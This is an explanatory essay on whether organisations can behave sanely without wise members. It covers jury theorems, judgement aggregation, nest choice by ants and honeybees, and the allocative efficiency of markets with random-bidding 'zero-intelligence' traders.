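# Can organisations behave sanely without any individual being wise?

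## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An organisation is a group whose members act under common rules towards some aim, such as a court, a hospital, an airline or a company. Often no single member makes its decisions. A court can convict although one of its judges voted to acquit, and a large company may set its prices through so many offices that nobody could reconstruct the whole reasoning. People have long disputed whether such a body can decide well when no member understands the whole problem. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983), a survey of the mathematics of group judgement, gives two of the old answers on its first page. Aristotle thought that the many, each of them ordinary, might together prove better than the few, while Thomas Carlyle did not believe in "the collective wisdom of individual ignorance".

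The same question comes up outside parliaments and juries, as when biologists study insect colonies and economists study markets. It also applies to two newer kinds of organisation. AI companies are run by people and develop advanced AI systems. AI-agent organisations consist of several AI agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal.

A wise individual is a member of an organisation who understands the whole problem and would decide it well alone. An organisation is sane if it serves its stated aims consistently, notices its errors before they do serious harm, and corrects them. A committee that once made the right decision by accident is not sane by this definition. The definition does not require any member to be wise, so whether an organisation can be sane without wise members remains an open question.

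### What "sane" can mean

In ordinary speech, "sane" covers four qualities, and an organisation can have one without another. It may be consistent, meaning that its actions don't undo each other. It may judge accurately, meaning that most of what it believes about the world is true. It may recover well from its errors. And its aims may be worth pursuing. A firm that plans every department around the same wrong forecast is consistent but inaccurate. A flood agency judges accurately but recovers badly if its analysts are right and its budget office never reads their work.

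Whether the aims are worthwhile is the question most separate from the rest. A cigarette manufacturer could price its brands consistently, forecast demand closely and withdraw a failing product within weeks, all with the aim of selling more cigarettes. *Organizations as Artificial Intelligences*, by Csaszar and Steinberger, treats organisations as artificial systems that pursue goals. It reviews a definition on which acting rationally means doing as well as possible on a given measure of performance, whatever process produces the action. That measure is set from outside the system. A thermostat, the standard example of a system that steers by feedback, will hold a bedroom at 35 degrees if somebody sets it to 35. The definition of a sane organisation has the same limit, since it refers to *stated* aims. An organisation can therefore be sane in this sense without being good, and a well-run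 organisation with a bad aim will probably do more harm than a muddled one.

Many organisations fall short even of this narrow standard. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* gives several reasons. Separate departments form beliefs by different methods, and someone has to combine them. Interested parties inside and outside the organisation push for the result they want. Sub-agencies that disagree can pursue policies that defeat each other, and goals change as the balance between factions changes. The essay concludes, by analogy with the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, that no organisational design can guarantee a high degree of rationality in a large organisation. The analogy is not a proof, and the comparison understates how much individuals also contradict themselves and change their minds. But the essay seems right about how organisations go wrong, which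 means that when an organisation does behave sanely, we need to explain why.

### Three things that might replace wisdom

A procedure is a fixed rule for what to do or check, which an organisation's members can follow without understanding why it works. In many shops, two people count the till each evening and both sign the total. A new employee can do this on the first day without having thought about arithmetic mistakes or theft, and the count still guards against both.

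Aggregation is a rule that turns many separate judgements into one decision, such as a vote, a quorum or a price. When visitors to a fair guess the number of sweets in a jar, the average may be closer to the true number than most of the guesses. Aggregation often works together with convergence, in which repeated small steps move towards a stable decision and no step requires an overview. For example, people who cross a field tend to walk where the grass is already flat, and after some weeks there is one path that nobody planned. The path may be a poor route if the first few walkers were lost.

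Selection pressure is a process that makes some organisations, practices or products survive or spread more than others, regardless of what anyone intended. If the bad restaurants on a street close and the good ones stay, the food on that street improves although no cook has learned anything. How strongly competition does this among firms is an empirical question. But selection works on a proxy, the measurable thing that is actually rewarded, rather than on the aim itself. Restaurants survive on takings, and a good corner site can bring in takings without good food. *The Independence Thesis in Practice* (Rich and Liu, 2024) borrows a clearer example from biology. Bull elk with larger antlers win more access to females, so selection has made antlers grow, even though every bull would be better off if all antlers were half the size, because the present ones catch in the forest and slow the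 animals' escape from predators.

### How much a vote can add

Aggregation has the clearest mathematics of the three. Its central result dates from 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group choosing by simple majority between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, with *p* above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

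To see why, suppose three voters are each independently right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.648, almost five percentage points higher than any member's. List and Goodin (2001) calculated in *Epistemic Democracy* how the gain grows in larger groups. The table combines their figures for 11, 51 and 101 voters with results from the three-voter formula. The bottom row is the mirror image of the top one.

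| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| 51% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 58.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% | 7.4% | 2.1% |

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 people is almost always right, even though no individual's judgement has improved. At 51%, accuracy rises slowly with group size, and even 1,001 voters reach only 73.7%. Below 50%, the effect reverses. Voters who are right 40% of the time do worse together than alone, and adding more of them makes a wrong decision more likely.

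A group also can't tell from the vote itself which of these situations it is in. Goodin points out in a separate article that a 60 to 40 split is equally consistent with voters who are right 60% of the time and voters who are right 40% of the time. Somebody needs outside evidence to tell the two apart. However, the threshold of one half applies only to choices between two options. List and Goodin proved that when there are more options and the one with the most votes wins, it is enough for each voter to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. For example, if 101 voters each have a 40% chance of picking the correct option and 30%, 20% and 10% chances of picking the three wrong ones, the correct option wins 87.3% of the time.

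Independence is the condition to worry about most. Correlated errors are mistakes that members tend to make together, so combining their judgements does not cancel them. A secret ballot does not prevent these errors because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), they come mainly from common causes. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same lying witness, learned the same concepts and perhaps sat in the same hot room, so whatever misled one of them has probably misled the rest.

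Even a little copying can cancel the benefit of voting in a very large group. Grofman and colleagues discuss a group in which each voter copies an opinion leader one time in five. Everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when judging alone. If the leader is right, the expected share of correct votes is 68%. If the leader is wrong, it is 48%. In a very large group the majority therefore votes as the leader does and is right 60% of the time, no more often than one person judging alone, although four votes in five are still independent. Grofman and colleagues state this for groups of every size, which is too strong. Under their model, a majority of 101 voters is right about 72% of the time, compared with about 98% if everyone votes independently. With 1,001 voters, the model's figure falls to about 64%.

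Treating votes as independent once the shared evidence is held fixed does not save the theorem, because another condition then fails. When the evidence is misleading, voters are more often wrong than right, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore rejects the idea of an infallible crowd and keeps the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable. According to *Value of independence between experts*, no purely formal proof can show that more autonomous experts are more reliable. The argument also needs an assumption about how they reason, and the article suggests that a group with a wider range of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a false hypothesis. A group's reliability therefore depends much less on its size than on how much its members' errors differ, which has to be measured for any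 real group, whether of jurors or of AI models.

### Consistent judges, inconsistent court

Condorcet's theorem concerns one question at a time. Organisations usually face several logically connected questions, and voting on these can produce inconsistent answers even where it improves accuracy. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a court of three judges. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

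| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three judges reasons consistently, but majorities hold that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that the defendant is not liable, which together contradict the law that all three accept. This is the discursive dilemma. The same judgments clear the defendant if the court votes only on liability, but make the defendant liable if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them.

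A group that votes on the premises can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They are to do so if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each premise has a majority of two to one, so a vote on the premises would make them give up the pay rise.

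Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgements can accept any mixture of individually consistent views, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, and always deliver a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A group has to give up at least one of these. It can let one person settle conflicts, or it can rank the questions and let the answers to some determine the answers to others, as a vote on the premises does. It can also demand very large majorities and leave many questions undecided. With three linked questions, consistency takes a majority of more than two-thirds. On a bench of three that means unanimity, so the court in the table would decide nothing. Simple majorities do stay consistent if the members' views happen to line up along a single scale (for an odd number of members). Discussion may help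 to bring that about, though List and Pettit do not promise it.

### The independence thesis

The court is one example of a wider claim. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) gave that name to the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. If both are true, advice that is good for a person may not be good for an organisation, and vice versa.

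They proved versions of both statements in a model of scientific research. Scientists repeatedly choose among several options, such as rival theories to work on. The result of each attempt depends partly on chance, and each scientist sees her own results and those of her neighbours in a network. A method succeeds if the probability of choosing a best option approaches one as research goes on.

Suppose a scientist mostly works on whatever has done best so far, but in round *n* tries something else with probability 1/*n*ᵏ, where *k* is the number of people whose results she sees, including her own. If she works alone, she experiments with probability 1/*n*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she returns to every option infinitely often and eventually finds the best one. If two such scientists share their results, each sees twice the evidence and experiments less, with probability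 1/*n*². The sum of these probabilities is finite, so there is a positive probability that early bad luck leads both to drop the best option and never return to it, even though either would eventually have found it alone.

The reverse case uses stubborn scientists. Each has a favourite option, which she tries with probability 1/*n* when something else looks better; otherwise she works on whatever has done best so far. Alone, she starts with her favourite and never tries another, whether or not it is the best. But in a connected network where every option is at least one scientist's favourite, someone always keeps returning to the best option. Her neighbours see the results and switch to it, then their neighbours do, and eventually everyone settles on an optimal option.

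This clearly demonstrates that a group can succeed even when each member would fail alone, but the result is narrower than it sounds. The stubborn scientists do follow good evidence once they see it, but they aren't in the habit of looking for it. The result also concerns the infinite long run and doesn't show how long a real community would have to wait. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also proved a limit to the thesis, because one robust kind of individual competence does carry over to the group. If a method finds the best option in any network, however badly the neighbours behave, it still works when everyone adopts it.

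Rich and Liu accept that a group of irrational members can be rational, but doubt that this is common outside models. It is unsurprising when sensible people fail to coordinate, but if people's errors systematically helped their group, that would be "quite a coincidence" and would need explaining. Their example is the information cascade, in which people act in turn and each sees only what the others did. A few bogus reviews fill a restaurant, later diners follow the crowd against their own information, and the whole town ends up at the wrong restaurant. A diner who ignores the crowd gives everyone else fresh evidence, yet the usual analysis counts that diner as irrational. Rich and Liu suggest treating the behaviour as a form of cooperation and looking for the reasons a person might have to cooperate.

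Their demand seems fair for organisations too. Anyone who claims that unwise members add up to a sane organisation should explain why the members' failings fit together so well.

### Has the wisdom only moved?

One such account is that somebody arranged it, which raises the main objection to the idea. Perhaps the wisdom has moved from the members to whoever designed the rules. Somebody decided to ask 101 people separately rather than in a meeting, and somebody made sure that every theory had someone to defend it. Grofman and colleagues give the example of a group of five, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority is right just under 88% of the time, which is worse than either good judge alone. If the two good judges get a vote each and the three weaker ones share a single vote, accuracy rises to about 93%. That is better than any member alone, but whoever wrote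 the rule had to know who the good judges were.

The objection is partly right, but it treats two kinds of knowledge as one. The shopkeeper who first ordered two people to count the till understood a recurring kind of mistake. She did not need to know whether tonight's total is correct, and the rule still works after she has sold the shop. Institutional memory consists of lessons stored in rules and records, where they outlast the people who learned them. It can apply one person's insight to thousands of later decisions that she could not have made, but it can also preserve a rule long after the reason for it has gone.

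A designer can learn some of what they need to know from the group itself. Grofman and colleagues include a theorem on marking a true-false exam without an answer key. If the members judge independently and are mostly right, how often a person agrees with the majority can be used to estimate how accurate that person is. The designer could then use past votes to set the weights in the group of five. Correlated errors would undermine this method, because it would give the most weight to the people who most consistently share the common mistake.

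Some rules may not have even a hidden designer, because selection kept the groups that happened to follow them. But selection favours whatever survives and spreads, as with the elk, and perhaps nobody in the organisation can tell when this has stopped serving the aim.

Choosing what a rule is for seems to be the hardest part to hand over to a rule. List and Pettit make a related point about courts and committees, which is that the propositions themselves don't determine which are premises and which are conclusions, and people with different background assumptions will rank them differently. If people vote on the ranking, they still have to decide how to run that vote. Somebody has to choose, or leave the choice to accident. How much wisdom the choice takes, and how often somebody has to make it again, probably differ a great deal between an ant colony and a hospital. General argument will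 not settle this, so we need to look at cases and ask five questions about each.

1. *What do the members lack?* It may be information, skill, time, honesty or an overview. Pooling votes can make up for scattered information, and does nothing for a bias that everybody shares.
2. *Which rule or pressure makes up for it?* If taking the rule away would change nothing, the credit belongs elsewhere, perhaps to a few wise members after all.
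3. *Where did that rule come from?* A designer, slow trial and error and selection among rivals give very different answers to the objection about hidden wisdom.
4. *What does it optimise?* The stated aim and the proxy can agree for years before they part.
5. *When does it fail?* Voters drop below one half, errors become correlated, conditions change under an old procedure. It matters a good deal whether anyone inside the organisation is placed to notice.

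## Ant colonies choosing a nest

An ant colony has no manager or written rules, yet it regularly chooses a new nest, and its survival depends on that choice. Biologists have studied this most closely in *Temnothorax*, a genus of tiny ants that live in rock crevices, hollow twigs and acorns. A colony of 50 to 200 ants can fit into a single nutshell. These nests rot or break, so colonies often have to move, and researchers can start a move in the laboratory by lifting the roof off the nest.

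### How a colony moves house

When the nest breaks, about a quarter of the workers go out as scouts to search for a new one (Tyler, Vassie and Sasaki, 2024, *Does the history of option quality affect nest site choice*). A scout that finds a cavity goes in and judges it. *Temnothorax* ants like a dark interior, which suggests thick walls, and a narrow entrance, which is easier to defend. If the scout finds the cavity good enough, she returns and leads a single nestmate there in what biologists call a tandem run. The nestmate inspects the cavity herself. If she accepts it, she fetches another ant in the same way; otherwise she keeps searching.

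Once the number of ants in a new nest reaches a threshold, called the quorum, the scouts there stop leading nestmates in tandem runs and start carrying them, which is much faster. They carry the queen, the brood and what Pratt (2005), in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, calls the colony's passive majority. Most of the colony therefore has no part in choosing its new nest.

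*Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* reports that a scout relies first on her own inspection of a nest and responds only later to the number of nestmates there. This order matters because scouts who counted the ants before inspecting the nest would mostly be copying whoever came first.

### A choice without a comparison

Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, argued that a colony can choose a nest without any ant comparing two. In their account each scout has a fixed standard. She accepts a nest that exceeds it, and otherwise forgets the nest and keeps searching.

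Suppose ten scouts are looking for a home and there are two nests, one better than the other. Four scouts would accept either nest, three would accept only the better one, and three would accept neither. If the first four split evenly, the better nest gets five supporters and the poorer one gets two. The colony favours the better nest, although no ant has compared them.

This works because the scouts have different standards for a good enough nest. If all ten had the same standard and made no mistakes, they would treat the two nests alike unless the standard fell between the two in quality. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) reports such variation among workers of another ant species, *Myrmica kotokui*.

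Recruitment then widens the lead. In the example, seven in ten ants accept the better nest and four in ten accept the poorer one. If every supporter fetches one nestmate per round, support grows by 70% a round at the better nest and by 40% at the poorer one. After two rounds, the better nest's five supporters have become about 14, and the poorer nest's two have become about 4. The colony converges on the better nest as individual ants keep leading nestmates to the sites they support.

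Robinson and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation where ants also misjudge the nests they visit. The ants' standards average 5 on an arbitrary scale, the good nest scores 6 and the poor one 4, and both the standards and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The good nest's perceived score therefore exceeds an ant's standard by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of √2, so ants accept the good nest on 76% of visits and the poor one on 24%.

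A real ant's standard is hard to measure, so these values are guesses. But the simulation reproduced a pattern that had looked like good evidence that ants compare nests. In an older experiment, 92% of the ants that switched between a good and a poor nest ended up recruiting to the good one. The simulated ants did so 98% of the time, even though they had no memory of any other nest.

The even split in the example favours the colony. If the poorer nest is much closer, all four easy-going scouts may find it first, making the count four to three for the wrong nest. However, the University of Bristol describes an experiment in which real colonies chose the better nest although it was nine times further away. PCT's *How house hunting ants choose the best home* reports that 41% of the ants that first visited the near, poor nest later switched to the far one, while only 3% switched in the other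 direction.

Showing that real ants don't compare nests is harder. Robinson and colleagues put radio tags on 752 ants from six colonies and offered each colony one good nest and two poor ones. If ants compare nests, an ant that has seen the good nest and then a poor one should tend to go back to the good one. Only 20 ants saw the nests in that order. Eleven returned to the good nest and nine went on to the other poor one, about what chance would produce. Twenty ants are too few to settle the question, and Robinson and colleagues accept that ants might still adjust their standards to the nests they have already seen.

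A later experiment stopped individual ants from comparing the nests. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014), in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, fitted the new nests with automatic doors that read each ant's tag. An ant that had entered one nest could not enter the other until the colony had reached its quorum. Six colonies moved both with and without this restriction. The median time to a quorum was 38 minutes in both conditions, and the restriction didn't make the choices worse. With the nests 45 cm apart, all three colonies chose the good one both times. With the nests 10 cm apart, colonies often split between them in both conditions, probably because the doors separated leaders from their followers.

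Six colonies is a small sample, and the restriction may have changed less than it seems, because even without it only 13 of 115 active ants visited both nests. This also suggests that colonies ordinarily get by with very little comparison.

### Why decoys do not work on colonies

Seeing only one option can even be an advantage. Suppose a buyer hesitates between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. An estate agent shows her a third flat, which costs as much as the nearby one but is further out. She won't take it, but it may make the nearby flat look like good value and lead her to choose that one. The third flat is a decoy, an inferior option that changes how people choose between the other two. Honeybees and hummingbirds make the same kind of mistake with nectar.

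Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, tested whether whole colonies choose nests rationally. By their definition, a rational chooser judges each option by its own value, regardless of the other options. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes the experiment, in which colonies chose between nest A, with a dark interior but a wide entrance, and nest B, with a narrow entrance but a bright interior. The 26 colonies divided about equally between the two. Edwards and Pratt then added a decoy, for example a nest like B but even brighter inside, which should have made B more attractive to an irrational chooser. The decoys had no detectable effect. With 26 colonies, a small effect could have been missed, but Edwards and Pratt had expected the colonies to choose irrationally.

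Two years later, Sasaki and Pratt compared single ants with colonies in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (2011). They gave isolated workers and intact colonies the same choice between two nests, with and without an unattractive decoy. The isolated ants switched their preference depending on the decoy they had experienced, but the colonies kept the same preference.

The colony avoids this error because its ants seldom get into the situation that causes it. A decoy can distort an ant's judgement only if she has seen both the decoy and the nest it makes look better, and a typical scout in a colony knows only one site. If she finds the decoy, she probably rejects it and moves on. If she finds nest B, she can judge it only against her own standard. This is the sort of explanation Rich and Liu asked for, because it shows why the members' ignorance counteracts their bias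 so well. Averaging cannot explain the difference between the colony and the isolated ants, because the decoy pushed the isolated ants in the same direction and so made their errors correlated.

An inferior option can sway a few scouts without changing the colony's preference. In a simulation in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, a third, inferior option affected what some of the units chose, but the group's preference stayed the same.

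Dividing the work also helps colonies choose well when they have many options. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) reviews an experiment in which lone ants usually picked the better of two nests but chose almost at random among four good and four poor ones. Colonies did equally well with two nests and with eight.

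Their own experiment measured decision time. Lone ants took longer to choose between two nests than to accept a single one, as expected if they were comparing them. Colonies were faster with two nests than with one. In a colony, separate groups of scouts build up support for each nest at the same time, and the first nest to get enough support wins, so adding a second nest gives the colony another chance to finish early. The differences were only just statistically significant, and in nature a worker rarely has to decide anything alone. But the slower choices do show that single ants can remember and compare nests, even though a colony gets its consistency from how it distributes the work.

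Colonies that resist decoys can still have other biases. Over several days, Tyler and colleagues gradually darkened one nest, which made it more attractive to the ants, and brightened another. They then made the two identical and destroyed the colony's home. In the experiment where both nests had been equally dark on average, 18 of the 25 colonies that reached a decision chose the nest that had improved (the count is derived from the test statistic). Colonies that judged only the nests' present state would have had no reason to favour either. However, the real colonies may simply have remembered the last day on which the nests differed. Avoiding a worsening nest could also be sensible for ants that live in acorns, which decay.

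### When a colony does worse than one ant

Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, offered lone ants and whole colonies a choice between a dark nest and one whose brightness they varied. Colonies picked the better, darker nest more often than lone ants did when the two nests were hard to tell apart, but less often when the difference was large. In the easiest tasks, lone ants chose the darker nest 90% of the time and colonies only 80%, according to Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*.

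Positive feedback explains both results. When the choice is hard, a lone ant has only a few unreliable impressions to go on. A colony draws on the judgements of many ants, and each ant that accepts a nest brings others to judge it, so a slight difference in quality can grow into a clear lead. When the choice is easy, one ant that visits both nests can usually tell which is better, so a colony gains little from having more judges. It can still choose the worse nest, because feedback also enlarges a lead that arose by chance.

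Suppose chance reverses the starting numbers in the earlier example, so that the poorer nest has five supporters and the better one has two. The acceptance rates stay at four in ten and seven in ten.

| Round | Supporters of the better nest | Supporters of the poorer nest |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 28.4 | 26.9 |

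The better nest overtakes the poorer one in the fifth round. But if the quorum is ten, the ants at the poorer nest reach it in the third round and begin carrying everyone there. A larger difference in quality makes an early lead for the poorer nest less likely and lets the better nest catch up sooner, but it doesn't remove the risk. Sasaki told Yong that the ants at the bad site may not know that a much better one exists.

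In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) use a mathematical model to show that the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options. When that number changes, the group's preference can change too, which looks irrational to an observer. They regard positive feedback as a shortcut that is often fast and accurate but always open to such effects under some conditions. On this view, the decoy experiments show that colonies are consistent in the situations biologists have tried, but do not guarantee that they will be consistent in others.

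Ant colonies don't seem to choose faster when nests differ in more ways. Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, gave ten small colonies pairs of nests that differed in one, two or three features. Colonies more often chose the nest the researchers considered better when three features differed than when one did, but they took about as long to decide. However, brightness differed in every pair with three differences and in no pair with one, so the result may only confirm that these ants care most about darkness.

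Colonies that had ended up in a bright nest moved back to their dark home once they found it again, and nobody had to destroy the bright nest to make them leave. A colony can therefore correct a bad choice by moving again.

### Honeybees and the price of speed

Honeybee swarms, on which the biologist Thomas Seeley did much of the classic work, solve the same problem with a somewhat different rule. In spring the old queen leaves the hive with thousands of bees, and scouts look for a new cavity. A scout that finds one returns and advertises it with a waggle dance. An ant either accepts or rejects a nest, but a bee almost always recruits for the site she has found, and dances longer and faster for a better one. Robinson and colleagues suggest in their 2011 paper that good sites may be rarer for bees, which would make rejecting any site outright harmful to the swarm.

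A swarm with two attractive sites could split into two camps of similar size that recruit equally fast. Bees' stop signals help to prevent this. According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a scout committed to one site may give a stop signal to a bee dancing for another. A bee that receives several becomes uncommitted again, and other dancers can then recruit her. The swarm decides when the bees committed to one site reach a quorum.

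Stop signals can help a swarm of bees choose between two equally good sites, even though supporters of both sites use them. Suppose 60 bees support one site and 40 support the other. In the model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, losses depend on how often the two camps meet, so each camp loses the same number. If each loses ten, 50 and 30 remain. If the 20 uncommitted bees then join in proportion to the dancers they meet, the camps become 62.5 and 37.5. The gap widens because the smaller camp lost a larger share of its members, and it grows with each repetition. The swarm eventually settles on one site, which is better than splitting up.

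Bees also use stop signals to warn of trouble at a food source, such as an attack. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* explains that a single signal usually causes only a brief pause in the dance. Many signals together reduce recruitment, so one mistaken bee can't easily stop recruitment to a good food source. *Temnothorax* ants may have a similar signal, since scouts of one species sometimes mark a poor nest in a way that makes the colony less likely to choose it later. However, Sasaki and colleagues found no sign in their timing data that such signals slow a colony's choice.

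Both insects have to trade speed against accuracy, and the size of the quorum largely determines the balance. In the table above, a quorum of ten sends the colony to the wrong nest, while a quorum of 28 would have sent it to the better one. But a colony that waits for 28 ants leaves its queen and brood in a broken nest for longer, so the best quorum depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Species also seem to differ in how they balance speed and accuracy. Pratt fitted a model to the acorn ant *Temnothorax curvispinosus* and suggested that its relative *T. albipennis* may put more emphasis on speed.

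### A rule with a long history

Natural selection set the quorum and the amount of variation in the scouts' standards over many generations, as colonies that chose badly or took too long to decide while exposed left fewer descendants. This answers the objection that the wisdom must have moved to whoever wrote the rules, because the rules evolved without anyone, inside the colony or outside it, understanding the problem.

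However, the answer depends on ants in a colony having unusually little to compete about. James Marshall, a computer scientist who models insect societies, told Inside Science that in such colonies the individual's interests are the same as the group's. A scout gains nothing by praising a nest she knows is bad. But a manager in a company may gain a great deal by praising her own project, so a quorum of people who want the same promotion is much weaker evidence of a good choice than a quorum of ants.

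Selection also fitted the rule to the conditions in which the ants' ancestors lived. Each scout's narrow knowledge protects the colony against decoys, but it can also make the colony miss a far better nest that a lone ant would have found. Which effect matters more depends on how often each situation arises, and selection has in effect balanced the two for the ants. A human group that copies the rule is using one that selection has not fitted to the group's own conditions.

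A team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel gave groups of ants and groups of people the same puzzle, which was to move a load through a maze. Working in a group helped the ants but sometimes hindered the people, according to IFLScience's *Watch ants outsmart humans in the piano movers puzzle*. Pratt told Scientific American that limiting one's information can improve a decision, and that the hard part is knowing what to leave out. Ants inherit an answer, but a hospital or company that wants to use a quorum has to work out how many people should agree and what information each of them should see beforehand.

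## Markets of traders who bid at random

Ant scouts know little, but each one still inspects a nest and judges it. Economists can simulate a market whose traders make no judgments. They keep the market's rules, replace the traders with programs that name prices at random, and see how well the market still works.

The market follows the rules of the continuous double auction, which many stock exchanges use. Buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time. Only the highest bid and the lowest asking price count, and only a better offer can replace either. When a bid equals or exceeds an asking price, the two traders exchange one unit at whichever price was announced first. Everyone sees the best offers and the past prices, but nobody knows what the good is worth to anyone else.

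Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, traces the laboratory version to the economist Vernon Smith. Edward Chamberlin had earlier let people haggle in pairs, and their prices fluctuated. In 1962 Smith made all offers public, and within a few rounds prices moved towards the equilibrium price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers will supply. Later experimenters got the same result with as few as three to five traders on each side.

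Economists measure how well such a market works by its allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders realise. If a buyer values a good at 10 and it costs the seller 3, they gain 7 in total by trading. The price only determines how they split the 7, so a market can be fully efficient even at odd prices.

### One line of code

After the stock market crash of 1987, which the press blamed on computer trading, Shyam Sunder taught a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. His students wrote programs and wanted to compete against one written by him. Sunder recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that he and Dan Gode responded with a one-line strategy. A seller asked a random price between the unit's cost and 200, and a buyer bid a random amount between 0 and the unit's value. The program had no memory and no rule for maximising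 profit.

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) compared three kinds of market with the same supply and demand. In the first, twelve programs could choose any price from 0 to 200, even one that meant a loss. In the second, the programs followed the one-line strategy, which rules out losses. The third had human traders. The efficiency figures are averages that Duffy reports.

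| Traders | Allocative efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.3% | wild throughout |
| Random, barred from trading at a loss | 98.7% | wild at first, narrower by the end of each period |
| Human | 97.6% | close to equilibrium |

Gode and Sunder thought the result must be a programming error and spent months looking for it. They found many errors, but none that changed the result. They concluded that a double auction is efficient mostly because of its rules, regardless of the traders' intelligence or motives. Competition didn't remove any bad traders, so the selection of firms by profit can't explain the result.

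### A market small enough to check by hand

Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers can supply it at costs of 3, 5 and 7. Each wants to trade one unit. The largest possible total gain from trade is 10, when the buyers at 10 and 8 buy from the sellers at 3 and 5 (18 − 8). A trade between the remaining buyer and seller would lose 1.

Now the traders deal in any order and at any prices that leave nobody with a loss, until no such trade remains. The buyer at 6 and the seller at 7 are the only pair who can't trade with each other. Trading can't stop after one deal, because at least one of the two remaining buyers values the good at 8 or more and can trade with any seller. After two deals, one buyer and one seller remain. If they are the buyer at 6 and the seller at 7, trading stops, and the other four have gained 10. Any other remaining pair will trade, so all six will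 have traded, for a total gain of 24 − 15 = 9. Random trading without losses therefore always yields 9 or 10, an efficiency of 90% or 100%.

The no-loss rule makes very little difference in this market, since forcing all six to trade would also yield 9. It matters once the market contains people who shouldn't be trading. If a buyer who values the good at 1 and a seller whose cost is 12 join, and all eight have to trade, the total falls to 25 − 27 = −2. Under the no-loss rule, neither newcomer ever finds a partner, so the total is still 9 or 10.

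Efficiency can be lower with other values. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example with buyers who value the good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and sellers whose costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best set of trades gains 15 in total. But if each buyer trades with the seller whose cost is 1 below the buyer's value, the five trades gain only 1 each, so efficiency is 33% even though nobody takes a loss.

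Random bidding itself helps make such pairings unlikely. A buyer at 10 draws bids from a wider range than a buyer at 6, so she more often bids enough to get a deal. Suppose that in the market of three buyers and three sellers, random pairs meet, each side makes one offer, and no seller asks more than 12. When the buyer at 10 meets the seller at 3, the bid is at least as high as the asking price 27% of the time. For the buyer at 6 and the seller at 5, this happens about 1% of the time. The market then reaches the full gain of 10 in about 54% of runs, compared with only 17% if every pair that could trade without loss were equally likely to trade next. The double auction strengthens this effect, because only the best bid and the best asking price count.

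### Is refusing a loss already intelligence?

Gode and Sunder treated the no-loss rule as a budget constraint that the market imposes on its traders. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, argues that the rule instead describes how the traders behave. Economists call this behaviour individual rationality, meaning only that people don't make trades that leave them worse off. A market can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has. But if she has $200 and the good is worth $100 to her, the organisers have no reason to stop her from paying $150, and no way of knowing that she shouldn't. To enforce the rule, they would have to question buyers about their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate it. On this reading, the fall from 98.7% to 78.3% shows how much the traders' own good sense contributes.

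Gjerstad and Shachat are right about whose rule it is. Despite the label "zero intelligence", the programs also have other advantages. Each one has an exact figure for what every unit is worth to it, while Duffy notes that people in auction experiments sometimes bid more than their own valuation. Tubaro adds that each program had to trade its most profitable unit first, which takes some consistency and is not a rule of the double auction.

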